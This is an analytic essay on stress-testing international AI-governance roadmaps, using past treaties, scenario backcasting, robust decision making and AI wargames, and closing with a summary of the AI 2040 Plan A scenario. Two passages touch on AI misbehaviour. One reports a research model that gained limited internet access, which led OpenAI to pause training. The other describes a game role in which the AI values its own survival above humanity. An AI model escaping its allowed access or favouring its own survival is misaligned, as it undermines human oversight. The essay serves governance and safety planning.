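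Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently than they would without it. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger punishment. In their example, two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if a breach brings two periods of retaliation. The deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 percent, which requires permanent retaliation for a breach.

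The argument implies that a tester should compare a proposed AI treaty with past agreements that required a similar sacrifice, though it does not prove that deep treaties fail, and the exact figures depend on the model. A ban on frontier AI would be shallow for a country with no AI industry and very deep for the United States or China. A hundred signatures from countries with no AI industry would therefore be weak evidence that the two powers will comply.

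### New START

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It let each side inspect the other's bases at short notice and required regular exchanges of data. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, the two governments agreed to halt inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry also complained about how parts of the treaty were being carried out. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States did the same in response.

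The limits largely held after the checks stopped. For three years running, the US State Department reported that it could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. It found no large-scale breach, though Russia may have gone slightly over for part of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Both countries had planned their nuclear modernisation around the limits, so neither may have had much reason to exceed them by then. If so, this is the kind of easy compliance that Downs and colleagues warn about.

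New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the American and Russian presidents had used in 2021. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, but the United States let the deadline pass without accepting. The two countries now have no binding cap on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue" on reducing risks. They have not begun negotiating new limits.

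An AI treaty could fail because of a dispute unrelated to AI. New START's verification broke down over the war in Ukraine rather than a disagreement about warhead numbers. In 2024, China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear stability in response to arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. *Nuclear Agreement*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the cut in Iran's enriched uranium at about 90 percent. The time Iran would have needed to produce enough material for a bomb rose from about two months to at least a year.

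The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect, and restored its sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that UN inspectors and the remaining parties continued to find Iran in compliance until July 2019, when Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In February 2021 it stopped the extra inspections the deal had introduced.

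The deal depended on successive American presidents wanting to keep it, and the next one did not. Better inspections could not have saved it, because the first party to leave did so openly. Planners who rely on sanctions relief or shared technology have to consider who will still provide it after an election.

The deal also included a penalty, known as snapback, that would restore earlier UN sanctions if Iran failed to comply. France, Germany and Britain triggered it in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned in September. But Russia and China rejected this as illegitimate, and Iran's government thought the sanctions were mostly "psychological", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Iran also resented that its early compliance had not brought the benefits it expected. UN inspectors have done almost no work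 in the country since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft included inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them before the convention opened for signature in 1972. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, and the programme was in breach from the day the convention took effect in March 1975. It grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production sites, many of them in nominally civilian organisations.

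The director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, and described the programme to British and American officials. Those officials raised it with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times over the next two years. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their posts. Nobody outside Russia knows whether or when it ended, and three military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

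A survey in 1985 could have recorded the Soviet Union as compliant. Any success rate for agreements with weak verification may therefore be too high, and researchers cannot say by how much.

The case is also evidence against the hope that one side's restraint will reassure the other. The United States had announced the end of its own offensive programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. American agencies fed the Soviets false reports of a secret programme until 1971, but Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that these reports did not affect the Soviet decision.

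### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to the WTO, it achieved universal ratification in 2009.

The protocol made it costly for countries to stay out. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and could extend the restrictions to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, or that were made with them, such as electronics. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives South Korea as the most important example of the restrictions' effect. Korea was on the way to making all the CFCs it needed, but it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the restrictions threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. Each new member shrank the market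 left to non-members, which increased the pressure on them to join.

The restrictions did not achieve this on their own. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but few joined until 1990, when members agreed on a fund to help with their costs. India and China had made clear that they would not join without such help. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the fund from those of the trade measures.

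Substitutes for CFCs also arrived faster and cost less than industry had predicted. That made the Montreal Protocol easier to comply with over time, and governments repeatedly brought its deadlines forward. It is therefore weaker evidence of how states behave under a treaty that gets harder to comply with.

Its members have not complied perfectly either. They were supposed to stop making one of the main chemicals, CFC-11, by 2010, yet emissions rose between 2012 and 2017. Scientists announced the rise in 2018, after measuring the air at remote stations around the world. NOAA, the American government's atmospheric research agency, reports in *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) that emissions fell by about a quarter in 2019, to roughly their earlier level. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

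The monitoring worked without permission to enter any factory, and the breach did limited damage to the ozone layer in the years it took to find. Inspectors of AI development would have no equivalent of a gas that spreads around the globe, and they might have much less time to find a breach.

### Climate pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires much less of its members than the modelled pathways do. Each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, yet the United States has left twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump began the second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

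The agreement survived both departures, but its members are not on track to meet its goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and preferably to 1.5 °C. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of about 2.8 °C this century under current policies, and of 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments fully deliver their pledges. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from governments not delivering their pledges, but most of it would remain even if they did. Under a roadmap with the milestone "all major countries have joined", Paris would count as a success despite inadequate pledges and incomplete compliance.

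### What AI companies have promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in them the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

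METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve companies had published such policies. So about three-fifths of the signatories had kept their promise to publish one, which was the easiest promise to check. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a company would give up a valuable model.

Anthropic's experience suggests how such a promise can fail. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

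This is the reasoning of a player in an assurance game, who holds back only if the others do. It may be sincere, but it would also suit a company that wanted to keep competing. Either way, a roadmap should not treat a company's unilateral promise to stop as independent of what its rivals do. The promise in this case lasted less than two and a half years, and the company could change it without anyone else's consent.

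OpenAI has twice paused work without an agreement requiring its rivals to do the same. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

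These pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice while its competitors continue. But a company that accepts a two-week delay to fix its own systems may still refuse a two-year delay because it could lose its position in the industry. The pauses are therefore poor evidence for any roadmap that needs a long pause.

### What governments have begun

Two government initiatives from 2026 do not yet have a record of compliance. In June, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, described the result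 as a licensing system in practice. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *The Information*, so outsiders could not check how well companies or officials were following it.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact is still a proposal, so a roadmap that relies on it assumes that governments will agree to it as well as comply with it.

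### How a yearly failure rate compounds

A small yearly risk adds up over a long plan. If an agreement has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, so its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In general, with a yearly failure rate *f*, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years |
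|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

A plan that needs a 90 percent chance of lasting 20 years can tolerate a yearly failure rate of only about 0.5 percent. Failure here has to mean the end of whatever the plan depends on. For New START, that could be the loss of inspections in practice, the suspension in 2023 or the expiry in 2026, and the choice changes how long the treaty counts as having held.

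The evidence above does not give a single rate to use in the formula. Helfer's 0.2 percent is the chance that an average member leaves an average treaty, and most treaties have far lower stakes than superintelligence. The individual cases are not a representative sample, because they are well known partly for having gone badly or unusually well. Even a long success is weak evidence of a low failure rate, since an agreement with a 5 percent risk of failing each year has a 54 percent chance of lasting its first 12 years.

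Whether the yearly risk of failure stays constant also matters. Suppose a tester does not know whether an agreement is sturdy, with a 1 percent yearly risk, or fragile, with a 9 percent risk, and considers the two equally likely. The average risk in the first year is 5 percent, but the chance of lasting 20 years is 48 percent, compared with 36 percent if the risk were 5 percent every year. If the agreement lasts ten years, it is more likely to be sturdy, and the estimated risk for the next year falls to about 3.4 percent.

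The yearly risk that an agreement fails can also grow. If it starts at 2 percent and rises by two percentage points each year, the agreement has a 31 percent chance of lasting ten years, compared with 82 percent if it had stayed at 2 percent. A limit on AI training could follow this pattern if better methods and cheaper chips made cheating easier every year.

### Why AI agreements could do worse or better

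Technical progress helped the Montreal Protocol by making CFCs easier to give up. It would probably work against a limit on AI, because inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would give members another reason to object.

Members would also have to discover violations much faster than in the past. The world learned of the Soviet programme after 14 years and of the CFC-11 emissions after about six, and both times the other members could still respond. If a covert project could build superintelligence in two years, a treaty whose members took that long to detect violations would fail, even if they eventually caught every one.

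However, the risk of losing control of superintelligence might deter some cheats. Neither treaty had this deterrent, because the Soviet Union could expect to control the weapons it built and a CFC factory posed no special danger to its owner. If leaders take the risk seriously, an AI treaty may hold better than its depth suggests.

A covert AI project may also be easier to spot than the Soviet weapons work, which could be done in ordinary-looking laboratories. But that will be true only while dangerous systems need big data centres, so the treaty's yearly failure rate in its first five years may be a poor guide to the next five.

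## How to test a roadmap in less cooperative futures

The record of past commitments shows how often cooperation has failed, but not how a failure would affect a particular roadmap. To learn that, planners can work through the roadmap in several uncooperative futures, run a simple model of its weakest part many times, or ask people to role-play the rivals.

### Backcasting one goal in several futures

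An ordinary backcast describes one route to the goal, usually through a world in which other people help. Van Vliet and Kok (2015), in *Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies*, tested a version that works back from the same goal in several different worlds. Their study was part of SCENES, a research project on Europe's fresh water up to 2050. The participants had already written four exploratory scenarios:

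- In *Economy First*, markets and global trade dominate.
- In *Policy Rules*, governments drive most of the change and care about the environment.
- In *Fortress Europe*, Europe closes its borders and tries to supply itself.
- In *Sustainability Eventually*, power moves to local communities that value the environment.

The method needs a goal, a set of scenarios like these, and people who know the subject. Each SCENES workshop had about 15 to 20 participants and lasted one or two days. It had five steps:

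1. Everyone agrees on one endpoint for 2050. It has to be specific enough to focus the discussion but leave room for action in every scenario.
2. Small groups each take one scenario. They list the obstacles and opportunities that it creates and set milestones from the endpoint back to the present.
3. Each group chooses actions that would overcome the obstacles and reach the milestones, and puts them on a timeline.
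4. The group summarises its timeline as a few strategies, which are the main sequences of actions and milestones.
5. All the groups compare results. An action is robust if every group chose it, or if the participants agree that it would work in every scenario.

The second step matters most for testing cooperation. A group can go through the six cases of defection and ask which are likely in its world.

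Van Vliet and Kok ran the method in ten places around the southern and eastern edges of the European Union, from Spain to the Baltic and the Black Sea. The participants produced about 500 actions, 350 milestones, 190 obstacles and 80 opportunities, which the organisers condensed into 130 strategies. Fortress Europe, the scenario with a closed and poorer Europe, had the most obstacles on average, and Policy Rules had the fewest. In Fortress Europe, there was little money for clean water, and the pressure to grow food at home competed with the goal of keeping water clean. A planner who had worked only in Policy Rules would have missed many of these problems.

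The workshops identified 59 robust strategies, between two and 12 in each place. Taxes, subsidies and investment programmes were among them in six places, and cooperation across borders or between industries in three. No strategy was robust in all ten places. Participants in the workshops on Lake Peipsi in Estonia found no way to reach their pollution target. That result was useful because backcasting can reveal an unrealistic goal only if it is possible for the exercise to fail.

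### What participants do with futures they dislike

Two of the ten groups worked only in the Sustainability Eventually scenario, partly because they were short of time and partly because they considered it the only desirable future. One of them later discussed whether its strategies would work in the other three scenarios, but the other never did. The method was designed to stop planners from assuming a friendly world, yet both groups assumed one. The organisers of an AI workshop should therefore assign the scenarios and have groups work through the worst ones first.

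Participants can also soften an unfriendly future while appearing to work within it. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes a Europe-wide exercise in the same project. Participants rejected an early draft of the security scenario as "overly negative" and rewrote it. Another scenario, Sustainability Eventually, included a split between countries with plenty of water and those without, which disappeared when the group worked back from its goal.

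The groups also ended up testing different goals. All of them started from sustainable management, supply and use of water, but each then put something else first, such as people's security in Fortress Europe and economic interest in Economy First. An AI workshop could have the same problem if its goal changed from "no untested model is released" to "no untested model is released unless a rival is about to release one".

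The Europe-wide exercise produced 243 actions, milestones, obstacles and opportunities, from which the organisers and participants drew 15 robust elements. But Kok and colleagues concede that none was fully robust. Technological development, for example, appeared in all four worlds but meant something very different in each. The groups said much more about when things should happen than about who should do them or how. The participants also listed "international agreements" among the robust elements. It is unclear who would sign them in a world where Europe has closed its borders, so the exercise seems to have missed a cooperation assumption that it should have caught.

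A Dutch exercise had similar results on a smaller scale. *Exploring the potential of combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenarios* (2017 study of the Dutch forest sector) describes a one-day workshop whose participants agreed on a robust strategy of marketing, public opinion and education. Foresters can work on all three without anyone else's consent, which is probably why the strategy worked in every scenario. The study found that the main benefits were "soft", such as giving participants a sense of ownership and making decisions easier to explain.

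Both kinds of workshop tend to favour mild, general actions, because an action that demands more of other people is more likely to fail in at least one scenario. In an exercise that Van Vliet and Kok mention, Svenfelt and colleagues collected actions by questionnaire and checked them against four scenarios. The vast majority were usable only in the two scenarios with a lot of government regulation. A planner who kept only the actions that worked in all four might have too few left to reach the goal.

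The method has two other limits. It doesn't assign probabilities to the four worlds, which may not be equally likely. Like Robinson's original method, it also treats the outside world as fixed, even though the plan may change it. Export controls on chips, for instance, could turn a cautious government hostile and create the world that the planner was only preparing for.

### One AI goal in four worlds

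Suppose the goal is that by 2035, every frontier AI model passes an independent test for dangerous abilities before release, including release of its weights (the numbers that let anybody run it). The goal doesn't mention treaties or agencies because they are means of reaching it and may not exist in every future.

The simplest way to make four worlds is to choose two uncertainties and take two values of each. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses a similar method. Its scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. A test of cooperation needs at least one uncertainty about cooperation, so this example replaces the speed of progress with relations between the United States and China.

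| | A few companies can build frontier models | Many groups can build them |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China work together | Joint rules | Leaky treaty |
| The US and China are hostile | Two blocs | Free-for-all |

In *Joint rules*, the path back from 2035 is short. Each government must accept the other's test results by about 2033, they must agree on the tests by 2030, and both need a law requiring tests. The main obstacle is that companies may persuade governments to loosen the rules.

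In *Leaky treaty*, both governments want the tests but cannot find every developer, so they have to work through the companies that rent out computing power and the websites that distribute models. They will still miss some developers, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. In one of CFG's stories, for example, outsiders remove the safeguards from a freely available model and pass on the altered copies, which criminals then use for hacking.

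In *Two blocs*, neither government will let the other's testers into its companies. But a model that helps terrorists make a virus threatens the country that released it, so each government has its own reason to test for that ability. It has much less reason to test for abilities that would mainly hurt the rival, or to accept a test that delays its companies by six months. The backcast therefore needs separate national laws and tests that take only days.

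In *Free-for-all*, no convincing path leads to the goal. Each government fears that testing would slow its own developers while others carried on, and it couldn't impose testing on most of those others. The group should record that the goal fails in this future.

The next step is to compare the actions.

| Action | Joint rules | Leaky treaty | Two blocs | Free-for-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty on testing | Works | Misses small developers | Nobody signs | Nobody signs |
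| National laws require a test before release | Works | Works on large companies | Works if the test is quick | Governments exempt their own companies |
| Cloud companies and websites refuse untested models | Works | Stops most releases | Works within each bloc | Developers go elsewhere |
| Researchers develop tests that are quick and cheap | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| Governments train independent testers and fund them in advance | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
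| Is the goal reached? | Probably | Nearly | Only for some dangers | No |

These entries are judgements, and a group that included a Chinese official or somebody who publishes open models might change several of them. The two actions that help in every world make testing easier but don't require it, while the actions that force developers to test depend on governments or on a small number of companies. This goal therefore depends on an unstated assumption that either governments cooperate or few enough groups can build frontier models for each government to control those in its own country.

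A planner should keep the treaty even though it fails in two worlds. In the Joint rules and Leaky treaty worlds, only the treaty can assure each government that the other's companies are testing too. The robust actions are a reasonable place to start, because money spent on them is well spent in any of the worlds. The planner then has to decide how much to invest in the treaty.

Some participants will want to add a sixth action, such as preparing hospitals and computer networks for the release of a dangerous model. This would help in all four worlds, perhaps most in Free-for-all. But it serves a different goal, because it reduces the harm from an untested release without preventing one. A group that adds it to the table and then declares the roadmap robust has changed the endpoint, as the water groups did.

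The four worlds all assume that the tests can detect dangerous abilities, and none includes a government that shuts down its own testing agency. The goal also does not cover a model that a company or army uses in secret and never releases. A second round could address one of these gaps by replacing an uncertainty in the grid.

### When four worlds are too few

The number of worlds grows quickly as planners add uncertainties. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, estimates that people can reason directly about four to six uncertainties at most. It cites a study by Hua and Belfield on whether European competition law would still work as AI develops. They considered four uncertainties with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations. They examined each uncertainty separately, but that can miss problems that arise only in combination. For example, a plan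 might survive either weak inspectors or light penalties but fail if it faces both.

A computer can check all the combinations if somebody can write the relevant part of the plan as a model. Researchers call the most developed version of this *robust decision making*. They designed it for what they call deep uncertainty. Maier, Guillaume and colleagues (2016), in *An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation*, define this as a situation in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible states are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. AI strategy meets all three conditions. An ordinary risk analysis would begin by assigning a probability to each future. Robust decision making begins with the plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

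1. State the plan, some alternatives to it, and what counts as failure.
2. List the uncertain conditions and give each a range of values.
3. Build a model that calculates the result for any combination of values.
4. Run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations and mark the failures.
5. Search for a simple description of the conditions in which most of the failures occur. This step is called *scenario discovery*.
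6. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, run it again, and compare.

In the fifth step, a common algorithm starts with every combination and cuts away one end of one range at a time. Each cut is the one that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining combinations. The result is a "box", such as "detection is poor and penalties are light". A good box includes a large share of all the failures and few successes. Cutting further usually removes more successes but also more failures, so the analyst has to choose where to stop.

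### A hundred futures for a treaty

The earlier calculation about secret cheating is simple enough to show how this works. A government gains 10 if its hidden AI project goes undetected, and the treaty fails if cheating pays on average. Three conditions are uncertain:

- The inspectors' yearly chance of finding the project is 5, 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent.
- The project takes one, two, three, four or five years.
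- The expected loss is 5, 10, 20 or 40. This figure already allows for the chance that the other members don't impose the penalty.

That makes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 futures. In each, the chance of detection over the whole project is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ, where *d* is the yearly chance and *n* is the number of years. Cheating is worthwhile if this chance is below 10/(10 + *L*), where *L* is the expected loss. For example, a two-year project with a 15 percent yearly chance of detection has a 28 percent chance of being detected overall. If the expected loss is 20, the threshold is 33 percent, so the government cheats.

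The treaty fails in 42 of the 100 futures. The algorithm's first three cuts remove the futures with yearly detection rates of 45, 35 and 25 percent, and the share of remaining futures in which the treaty fails rises from 42 to 50, then 62, then 78 percent. The final box contains the 40 futures in which inspectors have at most a 15 percent chance of finding the project each year, including 31 of the 42 failures.

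The same search on the other 60 futures gives a second box, where the expected loss is at most 10 and the project takes at most two years. It contains 12 futures, including nine of the 11 remaining failures. Two short descriptions therefore cover 40 of the 42 failures. The second is easy to overlook because the treaty can fail there even when the inspectors have a 45 percent chance of success each year.

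The planner can now compare improvements.

| Version of the treaty | Futures in which cheating pays, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 42 |
| Yearly chance of detection rises by 10 percentage points | 24 |
| Expected loss doubles | 28 |
| Both | 12 |

The 42 percent figure is the share of tested futures in which the original treaty fails, not its probability of failing, and it depends on which values the planner included. If the list of yearly detection rates also had 55, 65 and 75 percent, the treaty would fail in 44 of 160 futures, or 27.5 percent, although nothing about the treaty or the world would have changed. The boxes are more dependable than the total because they describe the conditions under which the treaty fails, and readers can judge how likely those conditions are.

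### Published uses and their limits

In *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American West*, Lempert and Groves (2010) applied the full method to a southern California water agency's long-term plan. They found that the plan could become very expensive if rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. Letting the agency adjust its plan over time removed 72 percent of the high-cost outcomes. Also speeding up two existing projects, on groundwater storage and water recycling, raised that to more than 80 percent.

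The agency had good models of rainfall, pipes and costs. No comparable model exists of how the Chinese leadership would respond to an American AI project. The largest computational study that Convergence Analysis describes generated scenarios but didn't test a plan against them. In it, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties about advanced AI with a total of 47 possible values, which can combine in 15,116,544 ways. They asked experts how likely they thought the values were and used a computer to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the answers. As Convergence Analysis points out, these scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, and there is little reason to trust experts' forecasts about AI. A planner could still use them as settings for a backcast, where a scenario can be unlikely as long as it is plausible.

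Generating futures mechanically is also risky. Maier and colleagues stress that a scenario should be a coherent story based on particular assumptions, and that sampling numbers from ranges does not produce one. In one of the hundred futures above, inspectors are very good at finding hidden projects, but the members hardly punish anyone they catch. That may be realistic, or governments that pay for good inspectors may also punish cheats. Running the model won't show which is true, so somebody has to look at the combinations in each box and ask how they could come about.

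The more basic limit is that a model tests only the defections built into it. The treaty model includes a government that cheats in secret when it gains from doing so, but not one that leaves openly, loosens the rules, or copies another member's cheating. A plan could therefore pass 10,000 runs and still fail because of a move that nobody modelled.

### Games in which people play the rivals

Games can be used to look for such moves. The organisers give each player or team a role, such as the American president or the head of an AI company, with its own goals and resources. The players act in turns that stand for months or years, and a facilitator uses a set of rules to decide what happens. To test a roadmap, the organisers would start the game at one of its milestones and record whether each load-bearing assumption held and, if not, who broke it and what reason they gave.

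*Intelligence Rising* is a well-documented game about AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in the short version. The designers have also made an online version but say they learn more from the board game.

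*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It concludes that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete, whether companies or countries. Players often made international agreements but struggled to maintain them.

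Games that ended well usually involved coordination. This finding is relevant to roadmaps that rely on one country or company winning, but it doesn't show how often games with coordination ended well. Suppose that 10 of 40 games ended well, and that the rivals coordinated in nine of those ten. If they also coordinated in 27 of the games that ended badly, only a quarter of the games with coordination would have ended well. A planner deciding how far to rely on an agreement needs that second figure.

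The conclusion also rests on what facilitators noticed and remembered, and some of them had helped design the game. If the rules make unsafe development likely to end in disaster, players will need to coordinate to avoid it. The games can show how people behave in that position, but not whether they would face it in the real world.

### Games of 2025 and 2026

RAND has since run many more games about AGI. Girven, writing for RAND, reports 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations in total.

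*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six of these sessions. Players advising the American president first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

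The players received the same facts but disagreed because of what they already believed, so the result of such a game depends heavily on who is invited. If a roadmap assumes that the US government will agree to a joint pause, AI safety researchers may accept the assumption and defence officials may reject it. Comparing the two groups would show which belief the assumption depends on, but not what an actual president would do. In these sessions, one such belief was that the first country to reach AGI would get a lasting advantage.

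Nobody in the scenario had to decide what China would do, since its programme was part of the briefing. The same is true of the four sessions described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), where the players formed a simulated committee of America's National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) ends with proposals such as better biological surveillance, early warning and intelligence work, most of which the United States could begin alone. These games test how one government might respond to a crisis, but they are less suited to testing whether a rival would keep an agreement, because no player has a reason to break it.

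A game based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027, assigns players to more of the parties. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen people. Other roles included the American president and the AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. The AI's abilities grew at the pace of the forecast, and a roll of the dice gave it values that put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

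These rules fix in advance some of what a planner may want to learn from the game. A game with a fixed pace of progress can't show whether a treaty would have slowed AI down by discouraging investment, unless the facilitator changes the pace. Adler also admits that an actual superintelligence would have made better plans than a human player could. The human side may therefore win such a game because a person is playing the AI.

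### How much a few games can prove

Even a well-designed game gives few results. Suppose players test the same treaty in six sessions and it survives every time. A treaty that fails 39 percent of the time would still survive all six sessions about once in 20 attempts, so this result rules out very little. Even for 43 successes in a row, the failure rate that would produce such a run once in 20 attempts is about 7 percent. These figures apply only if the sessions are independent and alike, but organisers often change the rules and invite people who know each other.

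Laboratory experiments are much simpler, so they can be run many more times. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired anonymous participants at random. Each played a company that could take safe or unsafe steps over at least five rounds, and ten on average. The main finding was that players developed less safely when they were behind. This supports the worry that the party most likely to defect from a roadmap is the one that thinks it is losing. But volunteers who have never met each other and have no voters or army to consider are poor substitutes for governments.

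A game is better at finding ways a roadmap could fail than at measuring how likely they are. One session can reveal a loophole. If the player in charge of China signs a testing treaty and then moves its best model into a military programme that the treaty doesn't cover, the planners can check that move against the text. They can also add it to the computer model, or write it into one of the four worlds and work back from the goal again.

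Organisers can also learn more from a small number of games by changing one thing at a time. They might run the same starting position twice with the same players, once with inspectors who report each side's progress and once with inspectors who report only whether each side is complying. The Armstrong model of an AI race suggests that reporting progress could make a later race more dangerous. If the players start racing in one version but not the other, the planner will learn more from their explanations than from the score.

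## A worked test of the AI 2040 Plan A scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed roadmap of this kind so far, which makes it possible to apply all the earlier steps to it. Its "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The same group wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, but it calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on a discussion forum credits the scenario to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario runs forwards, year by year, but like a backcast, its main version follows a path on which things go well.

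### What happens in the plan

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, gives a full summary. In the late 2020s, AI companies are heading for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can follow. The American president believes that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, and so proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts, and the plan then runs roughly as follows:

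1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design or make them, and inspectors from both sides check that they sell only to licensed customers.
2. They trace the chips that already exist, mostly through sales records and because large data centres are hard to hide. The authors expect them to find 98.5 percent.
3. They put nearly all chips, old and new, in licensed data centres that the other side audits.
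4. Companies publish their training methods, though not their models' weights. The authors call this "total research transparency".
5. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise at the same time.
6. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims that people intend.
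7. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few decisions, such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Humans still set policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to stop the growth of AI, while under Plan A people keep building chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a Plan A author, explains why. Governments can watch and guard chips, but a new training method spreads as soon as somebody leaks it. Extra computing power also lets developers choose methods that are safer but less efficient. For example, they could ban models that reason in a form people cannot read, and make up for the lost ability with more chips.

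### What the authors stipulate and what they argue

AI 2040 Plan A explicitly states its main stipulation, that American leaders make only good choices while everyone else follows their own interests, even when that means trying to thwart the United States. It then argues for two assumptions, that China would agree to the deal and that China could not profit from cheating.

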